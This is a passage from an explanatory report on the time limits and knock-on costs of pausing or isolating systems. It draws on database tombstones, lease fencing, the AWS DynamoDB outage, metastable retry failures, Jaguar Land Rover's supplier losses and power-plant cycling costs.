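A missed deletion can do more harm than a missed message, because the released system may pass the error on to healthy ones. Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of the same data on several machines, or nodes, is a well-documented example. Suppose three nodes hold a customer's order and a defence isolates the third:

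1. The customer cancels, and the database deletes the order. The first two nodes record the deletion with a dated marker called a tombstone. The third node does not receive it and still holds the order.
2. After ten days, the default value of a setting called gc_grace_seconds, the tombstones expire. The first two nodes discard them at a later clean-up and now have no trace of the order or its deletion.
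3. The defence releases the third node. The database finds the order there and nothing on the other two, treats it as new data and copies it back to them.

Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* calls such a record a zombie. In IBM's demonstration, which shortens the ten days to five seconds, a row was deleted while one node was stopped, and a query returned the row after the node came back. A query that reached only the other two nodes would not return it. Keeping every tombstone permanently would prevent zombies but take up more and more disk space.

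A node that misses new data reaches a different limit much sooner. According to Apache Cassandra's *Hints*, the other nodes save the changes that an unreachable node misses, but by default only for the first three hours. If the node returns later, some changes stay missing until the database compares the copies and repairs the differences. In the documentation's example, a node that receives 100 megabits per second and is down for ten minutes during a restart misses about 7 gigabytes, which take about two hours to replay at the default speed. Operators can raise that speed and can extend the three-hour window while a node is down. A defence that isolates a node could therefore extend the window, as long as it changes the setting on every node that may be saving data for the isolated one.

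Windows networks have a similar problem on a longer timescale. They store accounts and permissions in Active Directory, which is copied across servers called domain controllers. According to Microsoft's *How to detect and remove lingering objects*, tombstones there last 180 days by default. A domain controller that returns after that may still hold objects deleted in its absence. If strict checking is on, another controller that detects such an object stops accepting updates to that part of the directory from the returning one. If the setting is off, the object reappears across the network. Microsoft warns that a user may also keep access through a group that no longer exists. Isolating a server to protect a network could therefore help preserve access that the firm had withdrawn.

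Few defensive holds last 180 days, though a server kept as evidence might. A hold can also reach the limit early if a machine's clock is wrong or an administrator has shortened the limit. The default used to be 60 days, which Microsoft's *The Active Directory database garbage collection process and calculation of allowed intervals* describes as too short, partly because a new server could spend longer than that in transit. Upgrading the software does not change the setting, so an old network may still use 60 days. A defence should therefore read the limit from the network it protects instead of assuming the current default.

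### Acting on a lapsed permission

So far, the held system has lost something that it needs. The opposite hazard is that it resumes and acts on a permission it no longer has. Kleppmann (2016) explains this with two programs, or clients, that share a file. A lock service lets one client at a time change the file. The lock is a lease, because otherwise a client that crashed would keep the file locked indefinitely. Things can then go wrong as follows:

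1. Client 1 gets the lease and reads the file.
2. Client 1 pauses before it writes its changes.
3. The lease expires. Client 2 gets a new one and changes the file.
4. Client 1 resumes, unaware that its lease has expired, and overwrites client 2's work.

Checking the lease just before writing does not solve the problem, because the pause may come between the check and the write. A request can also be delayed on its way to storage. In one incident at the software platform GitHub, the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. An outdated check also contributed to the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025.

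Kleppmann's list of things that can pause a program includes someone accidentally sending it SIGSTOP, a standard signal for freezing a program on Unix-like systems. A defence may send the same signal on purpose. Isolation carries less of this risk while it lasts, because an isolated program keeps running and can notice that its renewals are failing. A suspended program cannot notice this until it resumes, and its next step may then be the write.

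Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lock service grants a lease. Client 1 receives 33 and client 2 receives 34, and each sends its number with every write. Once the storage has processed a write with 34, it rejects any write with 33. Client 1 can therefore act on an expired lease without damaging the file. Hazelcast, a maker of data software, builds such tokens into one of its locks.

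Fencing gives only partial protection. If client 1's late write, numbered 33, reaches the storage before client 2's first write, numbered 34, the storage accepts it because it has not yet received a higher number. Client 2 may then overwrite that change, having read the file before client 1 altered it. Fencing also works only where the receiving system checks the numbers, and the order agent cannot make every supplier or email service do so. Fencing does not save client 1's unfinished work either, so client 1 has to start again from the current file.

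Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, a locking method that does not produce such numbers. Its designer, antirez (2016), replied the next day, and Kleppmann granted that the reply made some good points but kept to his conclusions. Kleppmann did not think every lock needs this much protection. A failure may cost five cents or send an email twice if the lock only prevents duplicate work, but it could corrupt a file or give a patient the wrong dose of a drug if the lock keeps data correct. A firm can use the same test to decide which of its agents are safe to suspend without fencing.

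Some recent designs for networks of AI agents require fresh checks after a suspension. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) specifies an infrastructure through which agents from different organisations can find and verify one another. The network can suspend the servers that register and list agents by withdrawing their authorisation, which leaves the machines running. Before a server resumes, the network should confirm its identity, what it may do, and the order of the decisions that suspended and reinstated it. An authorisation can also be set to expire at a given time, even if nobody revokes it.

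Under Xu's rules, the network does not automatically resend requests it rejected during the suspension. The client has to check each one against the current situation and decide whether to submit it again. This reduces the risk of repeating a payment or acting on an old decision, but it leaves more work after release. The public log that Xu reproduces shows five suspensions, all on 4 June 2026 and each lasting about half a minute, so it provides no evidence of how well the rules work after a long suspension.

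### Smelters and tourniquets

Physical systems have time limits too, and exceeding one can be far more expensive. An aluminium smelter makes metal in rows of cells, called potlines, by passing an electric current through molten material at roughly 960°C. The current also keeps the cells hot, so their contents start to freeze if the power stays off for several hours. Switching the power back on may not restart a frozen cell, because the solid material conducts electricity poorly.

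On 1 December 2016, a fault on the electricity network in Victoria, Australia, cut power to the potlines at Alcoa's Portland smelter for about five and a half hours, according to Mining Weekly's *Power outage shuts potline at Alcoa’s Portland smelter*. One of the two potlines stopped, and Alcoa warned that the other might become unstable. Engineering News' *Alcoa says Australia aluminium smelter running at 30% capacity* reports that, three weeks later, the company said the plant had been running at less than 30% of capacity since the fault.

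In January 2017, Alcoa (2017) expected to need about six months to restore the lost production. The smelter returned to full capacity ten months after the outage, according to SBS News' *Vic Alcoa smelter completes restart*, so restoration took more than a thousand times as long as the outage. The A$230 million deal that the state and federal governments agreed with Alcoa does not show what the restart cost, because it was also meant to keep a struggling plant open.

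Tabereaux and Lindsay (2019), in *Lengthy Power Interruptions and Pot Line Shutdowns*, put the cost of an unplanned potline shutdown at tens of millions of dollars, most of it from lost production. At Portland, nearly all the lost production came after the power returned, so multiplying the smelter's hourly output by the five and a half hours of the outage would have missed almost the whole loss. Tabereaux and Lindsay also identify a growing risk in modern high-current cells, which lose heat quickly, so a time limit measured at an older smelter may be too long for a newer one.

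The San Ciprián smelter in Spain is a less clear case. Argus Media reports that Alcoa stopped production there in December 2021 and began a gradual restart in early 2024. The smelter was still partly idle when a blackout hit Spain on 28 April 2025. According to Alcoa's *San Ciprián Smelter Resumes Restart Following National Power Outage*, the company and its partner assessed the damage, then paused the restart until the Spanish government could explain the blackout. They resumed it in July after receiving assurances about the grid, and planned to finish by mid-2026.

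Mining Weekly's *Alcoa sees up to $110m loss as Spain aluminium smelter restart delayed* reports an expected net loss of $90 million to $110 million for 2025. That covers the smelter's whole year, and some of it would probably have occurred without the blackout. Still, the case shows that restoration may have to wait until the owner is confident that the interruption will not happen again. A retailer might likewise refuse to reconnect its order agent until someone can explain the alarm.

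A tourniquet is closer to a defensive hold, because someone applies it deliberately to prevent a worse loss. It is a tight band that stops bleeding from an arm or leg by cutting off the blood supply. The longer muscles and nerves go without oxygen, the more damage they suffer. Doctors conventionally treat two hours as fairly safe and expect severe damage after about six, but the outcome also depends on the patient, the wound and the temperature of the limb.

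Releasing a tourniquet late can cause a new injury. The returning blood carries potassium, acids and the contents of dead muscle cells to the rest of the body, which can stop the heart or damage the kidneys. Under American military guidelines, medics should try to replace a tourniquet within two hours if they can control the bleeding another way. After more than six hours, they should leave it on unless they can monitor the patient closely and run laboratory tests. As with the Cassandra node, simply lifting the hold eventually becomes more dangerous than leaving it in place.

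Prolonged tourniquet use has become a common problem in the war in Ukraine, because attacks often delay evacuation for many hours. Surgeons there have treated patients who lost limbs after a tourniquet was left on too long, including some whose wounds had not needed one. In those unnecessary cases, a reversible measure caused permanent harm because nobody reviewed it in time.

### Cliffs and slopes

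Some of these limits are abrupt, and restoration fails or becomes much harder at a known moment. With others, the risk rises gradually and any cut-off is a choice. The order server keeps its permission if it is released at 09:55 but loses it if it is released at 10:05. Releasing a tourniquet five minutes before or after the two-hour mark usually makes little difference.

| Held system | Time limit | What happens afterwards | Cliff or slope |
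|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra node missing new data | 3 hours by default | Some changes stay missing until a repair | Cliff, which operators can move |
| Cassandra node missing deletions | 10 days by default | Deleted data can return and spread | Cliff, though the harm may start later |
| Program reading a Kafka log | 7 days by default | Unread messages disappear | Cliff, sooner if the log has a size cap |
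| Active Directory domain controller | 180 days by default | Deleted objects return, or updates stop | Cliff |
| Aluminium smelter | Less than 5.5 hours at Portland | Restoration takes months | Steep slope |
| Limb under a tourniquet | About 2 hours by convention | Damage grows, and release becomes riskier | Slope |

People chose the software limits too, as the changes from 24 hours to seven days and from 60 days to 180 show. But once a limit is set, the software enforces it and anyone defending a pause can look it up, whereas no setting shows when a limb will stop recovering.

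A cliff looks like a slope to a defence that does not know exactly where it is. Suppose a firm isolates 300 servers at once. Each has a permission that lasts 12 hours, which it renews every four, and the renewal times are spread evenly. No permission lapses in the first eight hours, half have lapsed after ten hours, and all have lapsed after 12. Between eight and 12 hours, the share that has lapsed after *t* hours is:

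*p*(*t*) = (*t* − 8) / 4

For a single server with an unknown renewal time, *p*(*t*) is the probability that its permission has lapsed, and it rises gradually. Once someone looks up the time of the last renewal, the probability instead jumps from 0 to 1 at a known moment. More information about a patient can improve a doctor's estimate, but it will not give an exact minute when the limb goes from safe to lost.

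When the expected restoration cost rises gradually, the best time to end a pause depends on what another hour would achieve. In the invented figures for the order server, each hour of isolation costs $1,000 and a lapsed permission adds $5,500 to the restoration cost. If the renewal time is unknown, the chance of a lapse rises by 25 percentage points in each hour between the eighth and the twelfth. This adds an expected $1,375 to the cost of each of those hours, bringing it to $2,375. If a successful attack would cost the firm $100,000, another hour of isolation during this period is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than about 2.4 percentage points.

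After 12 hours, the extra cost of another hour falls back to $1,000, because the permission has certainly lapsed. The case for releasing the server is therefore strongest while the permission can still be saved. A rule that becomes more cautious with every hour would not account for this drop in cost.

### Fitting everything inside the limit

Continuity planners, who prepare organisations for disruptions, have two standard terms for such limits. The American standards agency NIST defines maximum tolerable downtime as the total time the owner is willing to accept disruption to a business process, considering all its effects. The recovery time objective is the longest a particular system can be unavailable before the effects on other systems and the business become unacceptable. It is normally shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime because a firm may still have to catch up on work after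 the system returns.

A defensive hold has to leave room for all of this. Someone must notice the hold, decide that the alarm was false, release the system, restore it and clear the backlog:

time to notice + time to decide + time to release and restore + time to catch up ≤ maximum tolerable downtime

Suppose the retailer can tolerate eight hours of disruption, so everything must be back to normal by 10:00. If it took four hours to start its review, as long as ECU Health took to open its central command centre, it would use half that time before anyone looked at the alert.

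The backlog takes up much of the rest. If orders arrive at a steady rate and the agent can work at twice that rate, clearing the backlog takes as long as the interruption did. The agent must then be working again within four hours, by 06:00. More generally, let *M* be the maximum tolerable downtime and *s* the agent's spare capacity as a fraction of normal demand. An interruption of *h* hours takes *h*/*s* hours to make up, so the longest interruption the firm can tolerate is:

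*h* = *M* × *s* / (1 + *s*)

With 25% spare capacity, the agent has to be working again within 96 minutes, by 03:36. The backlog would be smaller if few customers order at night, but repairs after release would use up some of the time. A timer that releases the server automatically would remove the wait for a person, but if the firm set it to the full eight hours, the agent would start on its backlog when it should have finished.

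## What happens to the processes that depend on a paused system?

The formula for clearing a backlog assumes that everything that depends on the order server just waits. But a program that gets no answer usually resends its request, and a supplier that gets no orders eventually runs out of money. If dependent processes fail during a hold, releasing the held system does not repair them, and their attempts to catch up can keep that system from working normally.

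### A database that was missing for 157 minutes

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other firms. At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. Engineers repaired the fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but some of the services that depended on the database took more than a day longer to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* explains why.

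This outage was caused by a fault, not a defensive pause, so nobody could choose its timing or warn the services that used the database. Far more services also depend on DynamoDB than on a retailer's order server. But a program that cannot reach a database reacts the same way whether a fault or a defence has cut the connection. The outage is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong after a release, though not of how often it would.

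Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. One AWS program regularly draws up a plan of which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. That night one copy fell far behind. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but this was no longer true when it reached DynamoDB's entry, and it overwrote a newer plan. Kleppmann's paused client fails in the same way, by acting on an outdated check. Another copy was deleting old plans and deleted the one just applied, which removed every address for the database.

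The deletion also left the records in a state that the software could not repair, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They found the cause within 50 minutes, but some of their internal tools had stopped working, and they had to get these running before they could go much further. They restored the addresses at 02:25.

The next problem was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, called instances. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server that runs instances, and renews it by checking on the server every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually lapsed while the database was unreachable. Instances already on those servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

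When the database came back, the management software tried to renew the lapsed leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 04:14, nearly two hours after the database had returned, engineers throttled incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 05:28.

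That led to a second backlog. A new instance can't communicate until another system sends out its network settings, and hours of these updates had piled up. Customers could start instances again, but many of the instances had no working connection until the backlog cleared at 10:36. Engineers then gradually removed their throttles, and EC2 was back to normal at 13:50.

Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, took longest to recover. Its machines use credentials that expire, and could not refresh them during the outage. When a machine's credentials expire, Redshift automatically replaces it with a new EC2 instance. EC2 could not start new instances, so the affected clusters (groups of machines) were stuck partway through replacement and could not process queries. Replacements began to succeed at 14:46, and operators restored the last clusters the following morning.

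| What had to recover | Back to normal | Time after the DNS repair |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' connections to DynamoDB | 02:40, 20 October | 15 minutes |
| Leases on EC2's servers | 05:28 | 3 hours 3 minutes |
| Network settings for new instances | 10:36 | 8 hours 11 minutes |
| EC2 as a whole | 13:50 | 11 hours 25 minutes |
| The last Redshift clusters | 04:05, 21 October | 25 hours 40 minutes |

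EC2's extra delay lasted more than four times as long as the database outage, and Redshift's nearly ten times as long. The leases lapsed gradually, so a shorter outage would have left fewer to renew, and the management software might have handled them. AWS does not say how long an outage the software could have handled, and probably did not know in advance.

Some of the dependent processes would have been hard to list beforehand. A defect made Redshift look up certain users in Northern Virginia, so customers in every region were unable to run queries as those users for about an hour and a half. Customers also could not open support cases until 02:40. The support centre had switched to another region as designed, but a system that supplies account details returned invalid responses that locked legitimate users out. A retailer that asks its staff what depends on the order server should expect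 their list to be incomplete too.

### Healthy machines removed by mistake

One part of the outage resembles a defensive hold much more closely, because software was removing machines from service on false alarms.

A load balancer spreads requests across several machines. AWS's has a separate system that keeps testing the machines and removes any that fail. On the morning of 20 October, this system began testing new machines before their network settings had arrived. It removed healthy machines when they failed a test, then restored them when they passed the next one. This switching put extra load on the testing system, and its checks began to run late. The delays triggered automatic failover, which directs traffic away from an entire group of data centres. Where the remaining machines could not carry the load, customers' connections failed.

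Engineers detected the problem at 06:52. At 09:36 they switched off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back into service and ended the errors. They switched it on again at 14:09. Meanwhile, the failed tests had led to the shutdown of instances that Lambda, a service for running small programs, relied on internally, and had left callers to some firms' customer service lines hearing busy tones or silence.

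AWS has since promised a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed tests trigger a failover. To see why this helps, suppose ten machines share a job, each running at 70% of capacity. If a defence isolates one, the other nine have to run at 78%. If it isolates three, the remaining seven are at 100%, and a fourth isolation overloads the rest. An operator can undo each isolation with the same command, so a defence that assesses each one separately would rate all four as equally safe, even though only the fourth causes an outage.

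A drawback of the limit is that if an attacker really has taken over four of the ten machines, a defence that may isolate only three has to leave one connected until a person approves isolating the fourth.

### Failures that sustain themselves

EC2's management software remained stuck after the database had returned. A metastable failure is one that sustains itself like this after the disturbance that caused it has ended. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace such failures to a particular kind of loop. Each component in the loop, taken alone, tends to return to normal after a disturbance. They measure its distance from normal with a number that its own actions never increase. For a server that can handle 35 requests in each step of time and has *Q* requests in its queue, the number is:

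*f* = max(0, *Q* − 35)

A system has a metastable fault if its components form a loop in which each one's attempt to recover can push the next one further from normal or stop it from improving. The standard example is a retry storm, in which clients resend unanswered requests and lengthen the server's queue. The server then spends time on repeats of requests it has already answered, so newer requests go unanswered and clients resend those too.

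Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, at least in their model, a metastable failure cannot happen without such a loop. A loop does not always lead to a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components work. Before any alarm is raised, a firm can therefore look for loops among the programs that use a server it may one day have to pause.

In one simulation, a server can handle 35 requests a step. Clients send 30 new requests a step and resend any request that goes unanswered for four steps, repeating this until they get an answer. After a small surge in new requests, the queue clears. After a larger one, the queue keeps growing even when new requests have returned to 30 a step.

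Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulate surges, not pauses, but their figures allow a rough calculation for a pause. This calculation is not theirs, and it ignores the time messages take to travel. Suppose a defence suspends the server for *D* steps while requests continue to queue. When the server resumes, 30*D* requests are waiting. It can process 5 of them per step in addition to new requests, so by the earlier backlog rule the queue returns to normal after 30*D* / 5 = 6*D* steps.

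This holds only while no client resends a request. A request that arrives just as the pause begins waits the longest, at *D* steps. If *D* is less than 4, the system answers every request before the client would resend it.

After a pause of five steps, this is no longer true. The first request waits five steps, and one that arrived four steps into the pause still waits about 4.4. Clients resend all of these requests, and the repeats further delay the requests behind them. From then on, every request reaches the server at least twice, so 60 arrive per step. The server can handle only 35, so the queue grows by 25 per step instead of shrinking by 5. Once waits exceed eight steps, clients send each request a third time.

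| Length of pause | Requests waiting at release | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 30 | 6 steps |
| 2 steps | 60 | 12 steps |
| 3 steps | 90 | 18 steps |
| 4 steps | 120 | 24 steps, or never if repeats go out just before the answers arrive |
| 5 steps | 150, plus the first repeats | Never, unless something else changes |

Extending the pause to a third step adds six steps to the recovery, and extending it to a fifth makes recovery impossible without help. The server has spare capacity for only 5 requests a step, which repeats use up once clients resend one request in six. A server that could handle 65 requests a step would recover from the five-step pause without help, because it could answer every request twice.

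"Never" applies only if clients keep retrying forever. Many programs give up after a few attempts, and people give up sooner. After a hold of several hours, most of the retailer's customers would have stopped trying. The danger then comes mainly from programs with no limit on retries, and from old requests still in the queue whose senders have gone. The server has to work through those requests before it reaches anyone still waiting.

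### Predicting the recovery

A temporary surge in demand can leave a server overloaded after the surge ends, even when clients limit their retries. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles an average of ten requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within nine seconds tries again, up to three times. Demand rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue is still full. Without retries, a queue of 100 requests would shrink by an average of 0.5 a second and clear in about 200 seconds.

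To predict recovery times without running many simulations, Alvaro and colleagues describe the system with two counts: the requests in the queue or being served, and the requests waiting to be resent. Each event, such as an arrival or a completed request, changes a count by one, and each kind of event has an average rate. Solving a set of linear equations then gives the expected time for a full queue to return to normal. They first tune the rates against short simulations because the untuned model gave inaccurate predictions.

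In this model, a full queue will provably drain because clients give up after a fixed number of attempts, but this can take a very long time. Recovery time grows in proportion to the length of the queue if clients don't retry. If they do, it rises sharply once the queue has room for more than about 75 requests, because waits in a long queue exceed the timeout. At ten requests a second, the ninetieth request in line waits about nine seconds, which is when its client tries again.

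In a second example, inspired by an industrial service, one server passes requests to another. Alvaro and colleagues write that the system might appear stable at first glance. They estimate its mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect a system's behavior, at 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. A firm would restart such a system long before then, so in practice it recovers only if someone intervenes.

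These predictions are for models of one or two servers, and no retailer's system is that simple. But Alvaro and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, report that models of three servers or fewer are enough to reproduce many of the problems they see in practice. Such a calculation takes between minutes and hours. It could give a defence an estimate, for each server, of the longest pause after which the queue still clears by itself.

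### Getting unstuck

Four remedies recur in these sources:

- **Longer gaps between retries.** Under exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failed attempt. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find that this eliminates the failure in their model, though some requests take longer.
- **New requests first.** The server keeps repeats in a separate queue and handles them only when it has caught up with new requests. This also eliminates the failure and avoids the delay that backoff causes.
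- **Throttling.** When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second, the stuck system recovered quickly.
- **Emptying the queue.** AWS restarted its management machines for this purpose, and throttled incoming work at the same time.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues consider turning away load, the usual response, inferior to the first two remedies because it treats a symptom. They are right about systems that a firm is still designing. But a security team that has just released a server from isolation usually can't rewrite the programs that use it. The team can limit how fast requests reach the server, so a defence could throttle requests after isolation and restore full service only when the queue is short again. AWS now plans to adjust its own throttling according to queue length.

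AWS could safely empty the queue because the management software could request the same leases again. Discarding duplicate orders would help the retailer, but emptying its whole queue would lose orders that customers believe they have placed.

Software that suspends machines can also be part of the loop. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A manager program checked for a regular signal from each active machine. If the signal didn't arrive, the program put that machine to sleep and woke a replacement. After several machines crashed, the others became too busy to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep too. Machines went to sleep almost at once but took longer to wake, so the load fell on even fewer machines. By the time the replacements were awake, they were overloaded too. The cycle continued after the crashed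 machines had recovered.

The redesigned manager wakes the replacement first and delays the sleep command. The cycle provably ends if the delay is longer than the time a machine takes to wake plus the time the manager waits for a missing signal. A defence that suspends a server on weak evidence could likewise start a clean replacement before stopping the suspect server, but a compromised server would then keep running for a few more minutes.

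In another incident they cite, an air conditioning failure made a server overheat, and a thermal manager put it to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it too hot. Both programs worked as designed. The defence on the retailer's network could cause the same problem if it throttled a server without reporting this to the load balancer.

### Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers

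Firms also depend on one another's systems, and a firm can't be restarted the way a system can. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) employs about 30,000 people directly in Britain, and about 100,000 more work in its supply chain. On 2 September 2025 it announced a cyber incident. According to JLR (2025), its first action was to shut down all its systems worldwide. Manufacturing stopped, restarted in phases from 8 October and was back to normal by 14 November. The shutdown was a deliberate defensive stop, though not strictly a suspension, and its effects on suppliers grew from week to week.

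By the second week, four suppliers had temporarily laid off roughly 6,000 people (Newsio, 2025), while JLR was still paying its own staff to stay at home. A committee of MPs asked the government what help it would offer.

By the fourth week, suppliers were running out of cash. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, warned the Chancellor on 25 September that small firms ["may have at best a week of cashflow left"], and that larger ones might begin to struggle seriously within a fortnight, according to Newsio. The next day, the Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack* (2025) reported a survey of 84 firms in the West Midlands. It found that 77% had been harmed, 35% had cut hours or asked staff to stay away, 14% were making redundancies, and 17% were seeking money from banks. The survey was quick, and firms in trouble had more reason to answer,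 so these percentages may be too high for the supply chain as a whole.

The BBC's *JLR suppliers with 'days of cash' left* describes a small supplier that had sold machinery and a truck and moved from two buildings into one. Restarting JLR's production lines would not reverse the shutdown's effects on that firm, which would still lack the machines it needed to supply JLR. An MP on the committee also said that suppliers couldn't plan because JLR had not been clear about when production would return. JLR had repeatedly extended the pause, most recently to 1 October. A supplier that expects to reopen next week may spend its reserves on wages before deciding whether to borrow or cut hours, a decision it could make on the first day if it knew the stop would last five weeks.

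The harm to suppliers continued after the restart. On 29 October, three weeks after JLR began making cars again, an accountant who had analysed surveys of the supply chain said that no new orders had reached its lower levels in recent weeks and that cash there had run out (Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce, 2025). By 19 December, firms that sell directly to JLR were mostly back in production, but smaller ones further down were still waiting for payments. The same accountant warned in *Christmas crunch time for JLR supply chain* (2025) that the two-week Christmas closure could put some of them out of business. That warning was a forecast and does not show how many firms closed.

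Payment terms alone could explain much of this delay. If every firm paid its suppliers 30 days after being paid itself, a figure chosen for illustration, money that JLR paid a direct supplier on 8 October would reach the second level on 7 November, the third on 7 December and the fourth on 6 January, three months after the restart. The firms at the end of the chain, often the smallest, therefore need the largest reserves in proportion to their size.

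### The attack or the shutdown?

Defending a pause requires comparing the harm it causes with the harm it prevents, but JLR's case allows only part of this comparison. In its results, the company attributes lower revenue partly to "the production stoppages JLR initiated", while its chief executive, in the same document, refers to a cyber incident that stopped production. Both descriptions are accurate, because JLR chose to switch off its systems in response to the attack and could not safely switch them on again until it had investigated.

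The suppliers' losses came mostly from the shutdown. They lost orders because the factories had stopped, and some went unpaid because JLR's invoicing systems were down, including one that had received nothing since 29 August. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (25 September 2025) reported that the company had increased its capacity for processing invoices and was clearing a backlog of payments. Suppliers needed to be paid even while no cars were being made, so restoring the invoicing systems earlier would have reduced the harm without restarting production. A defence that has to shut down many systems could likewise restore payments first.

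JLR reported £196 million in direct costs from the incident for the quarter to September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the incident affected more than 5,000 organisations and cost the country £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Most of that total was lost manufacturing output, according to BusinessCloud, and is therefore holding cost. The range depended on how quickly JLR could restore its operations.

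The ONS, Britain's statistics office, also recorded a 28.6% fall in vehicle manufacturing in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP. It found that vehicle output in the three months to November was 18.9% lower than in the previous three. If output was steady over the summer, September accounts for about half of that fall, and October and November together for the rest. The figures cover all vehicle makers, but JLR's shutdown and gradual restart are the obvious explanation for most of the drop.

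These figures don't show what would have happened if JLR had left its systems running. The attackers might have done little more damage, or they might have destroyed the systems and stopped the factories for longer. The shutdown may have been the right decision even at a cost of £1.9 billion.

JLR and the government tried to compensate suppliers. JLR set up a £500 million scheme that paid qualifying suppliers when it scheduled production instead of after delivery, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan. But according to the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce's *JLR support package not rolled out quickly enough for suppliers* (2025), the trade body for metalforming firms complained on 7 October that JLR was still working out how to pay its direct suppliers, and that firms further down the supply chain had little prospect of help soon. The MPs' committee later asked why the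 government had chosen a loan guarantee over direct support for those firms. JLR knew its direct suppliers and could pay them, but money for the firms below them had to pass through other firms that were also short of cash.

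## Can repeated short pauses do lasting damage?

Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers suffered from a single stop that lasted weeks. Many short holds can also add up to serious harm, even if each one ends well before any time limit. In the invented figures for the order server, a four-hour hold costs $4,500, well within the $20,000 the firm is willing to lose, but five of them cost $22,500. A defence that assesses each hold separately will approve all five, even though their total exceeds what the firm is willing to lose.

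### Adding up a machine's life

Engineers met this problem long ago in metal. A load far too small to break a part can still crack it if the load comes and goes often enough, which is called fatigue. The usual way to predict it is the Palmgren–Miner rule, which dates from the first half of the twentieth century. For each type of load, engineers find the number of cycles, *N*, that would break the part if it met no other load. They then count the cycles, *n*, that the part has actually been through, and add up the fractions:

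*D* = *n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + …

Engineers expect a part to fail when its cumulative damage, *D*, reaches 1. SolidWorks' *Theory of Cumulative Damage*, a help page for engineering software, explains that a *D* of 0.35 means the part has used 35% of its life.

Suppose a machine can take 10,000 short stops or 50 long ones. After 2,000 short stops and 40 long ones, *D* is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so the machine should now fail. Someone who checked each limit separately would think it had 8,000 short stops and 10 long ones left. By this formula, one long stop uses as much of the machine's life as 200 short ones.

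The rule's best-known weakness is that it ignores the order of the loads, so *D* is the same whether the 40 long stops come first or last. Fatemi, in *Variable Amplitude Loading*, notes that the order can greatly affect a part's life. When tests move from low loads to high ones, or from high to low, the part often breaks at a *D* other than 1. Engineers still use the rule more than any other because it is simple. Structural standards rely on it too, according to Calderon-Uriszar-Aldaca and Biezma, who propose a correction factor to keep its estimates on the safe side when loads come in random order. Anyone who borrows the rule for a defence should likewise call for a review well before *D* reaches 1.

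### What it costs to restart a power station

A defence that protects a factory or a power station may stop machines that, unlike an isolated server, wear out in this way. Power stations have the best cost records, because many coal and gas plants built to run continuously now stop and start as demand and wind and solar output change. Each start puts boilers, pipes and turbines through large changes in temperature and pressure.

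Kumar, Besuner and colleagues (2012), in *Power Plant Cycling Costs*, used earlier studies of several hundred generating units to estimate how much each start adds to the cost of maintenance and replacement parts. A start is "hot", "warm" or "cold" depending on how long the plant has been off. For a large coal plant, hot means less than about 12 hours, warm means about 12 to 40 hours, and cold means longer than that.

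| Type of plant | Hot start | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coal (under 300 megawatts) | $94 | $157 | $147 |
| Large coal (300 to 900 megawatts) | $59 | $65 | $105 |
| Gas turbine derived from an aircraft engine | $19 | $24 | $32 |

These are median costs per megawatt of capacity in 2011 dollars, excluding startup fuel. They are rough, as the cheaper cold start for small coal plants suggests. For a large coal plant of 500 megawatts, a hot start costs about $29,500 and a cold one $52,500. Keeping every stop under 12 hours therefore avoids less than half the cost of a cold start, and 50 hot starts a year would cost almost $1.5 million.

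Starts also cause breakdowns. At a large coal plant, each hot start adds 0.0057 percentage points to that year's forced outage rate, roughly the share of time lost to breakdowns. That is only about half an hour lost in a year of continuous running, and the failures may not come until years later. If an older plant that used to start three to six times a year suddenly has to start 50 times a year, parts may begin to fail within two to six years, according to *Update of Reliability and Cost Impacts of Flexible Generation on Fossil-fueled Generators* (Kumar, 2020), written for the body that oversees the western American grid.

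Repeated short pauses can do lasting damage quickly because two kinds of damage reinforce each other. Constant heat and pressure slowly deform metal (creep), and repeated starts cause fatigue. A part already weakened by creep fails after fewer starts than a new one. If the number of starts rises sharply, each start costs more than before, so a fixed price per start would understate the cost.

A falling cost per start also doesn't necessarily mean less damage. Kumar projects that in 2030, hot and warm starts at coal and gas plants with conventional boilers will cost slightly less than the 2012 estimates, partly because owners are spending less on ageing plants. But each hot start is projected to add 0.0194 percentage points to a small coal plant's forced outage rate, more than twice the 0.0086 estimated in 2012, so a larger share of the damage appears as breakdowns instead of maintenance costs.

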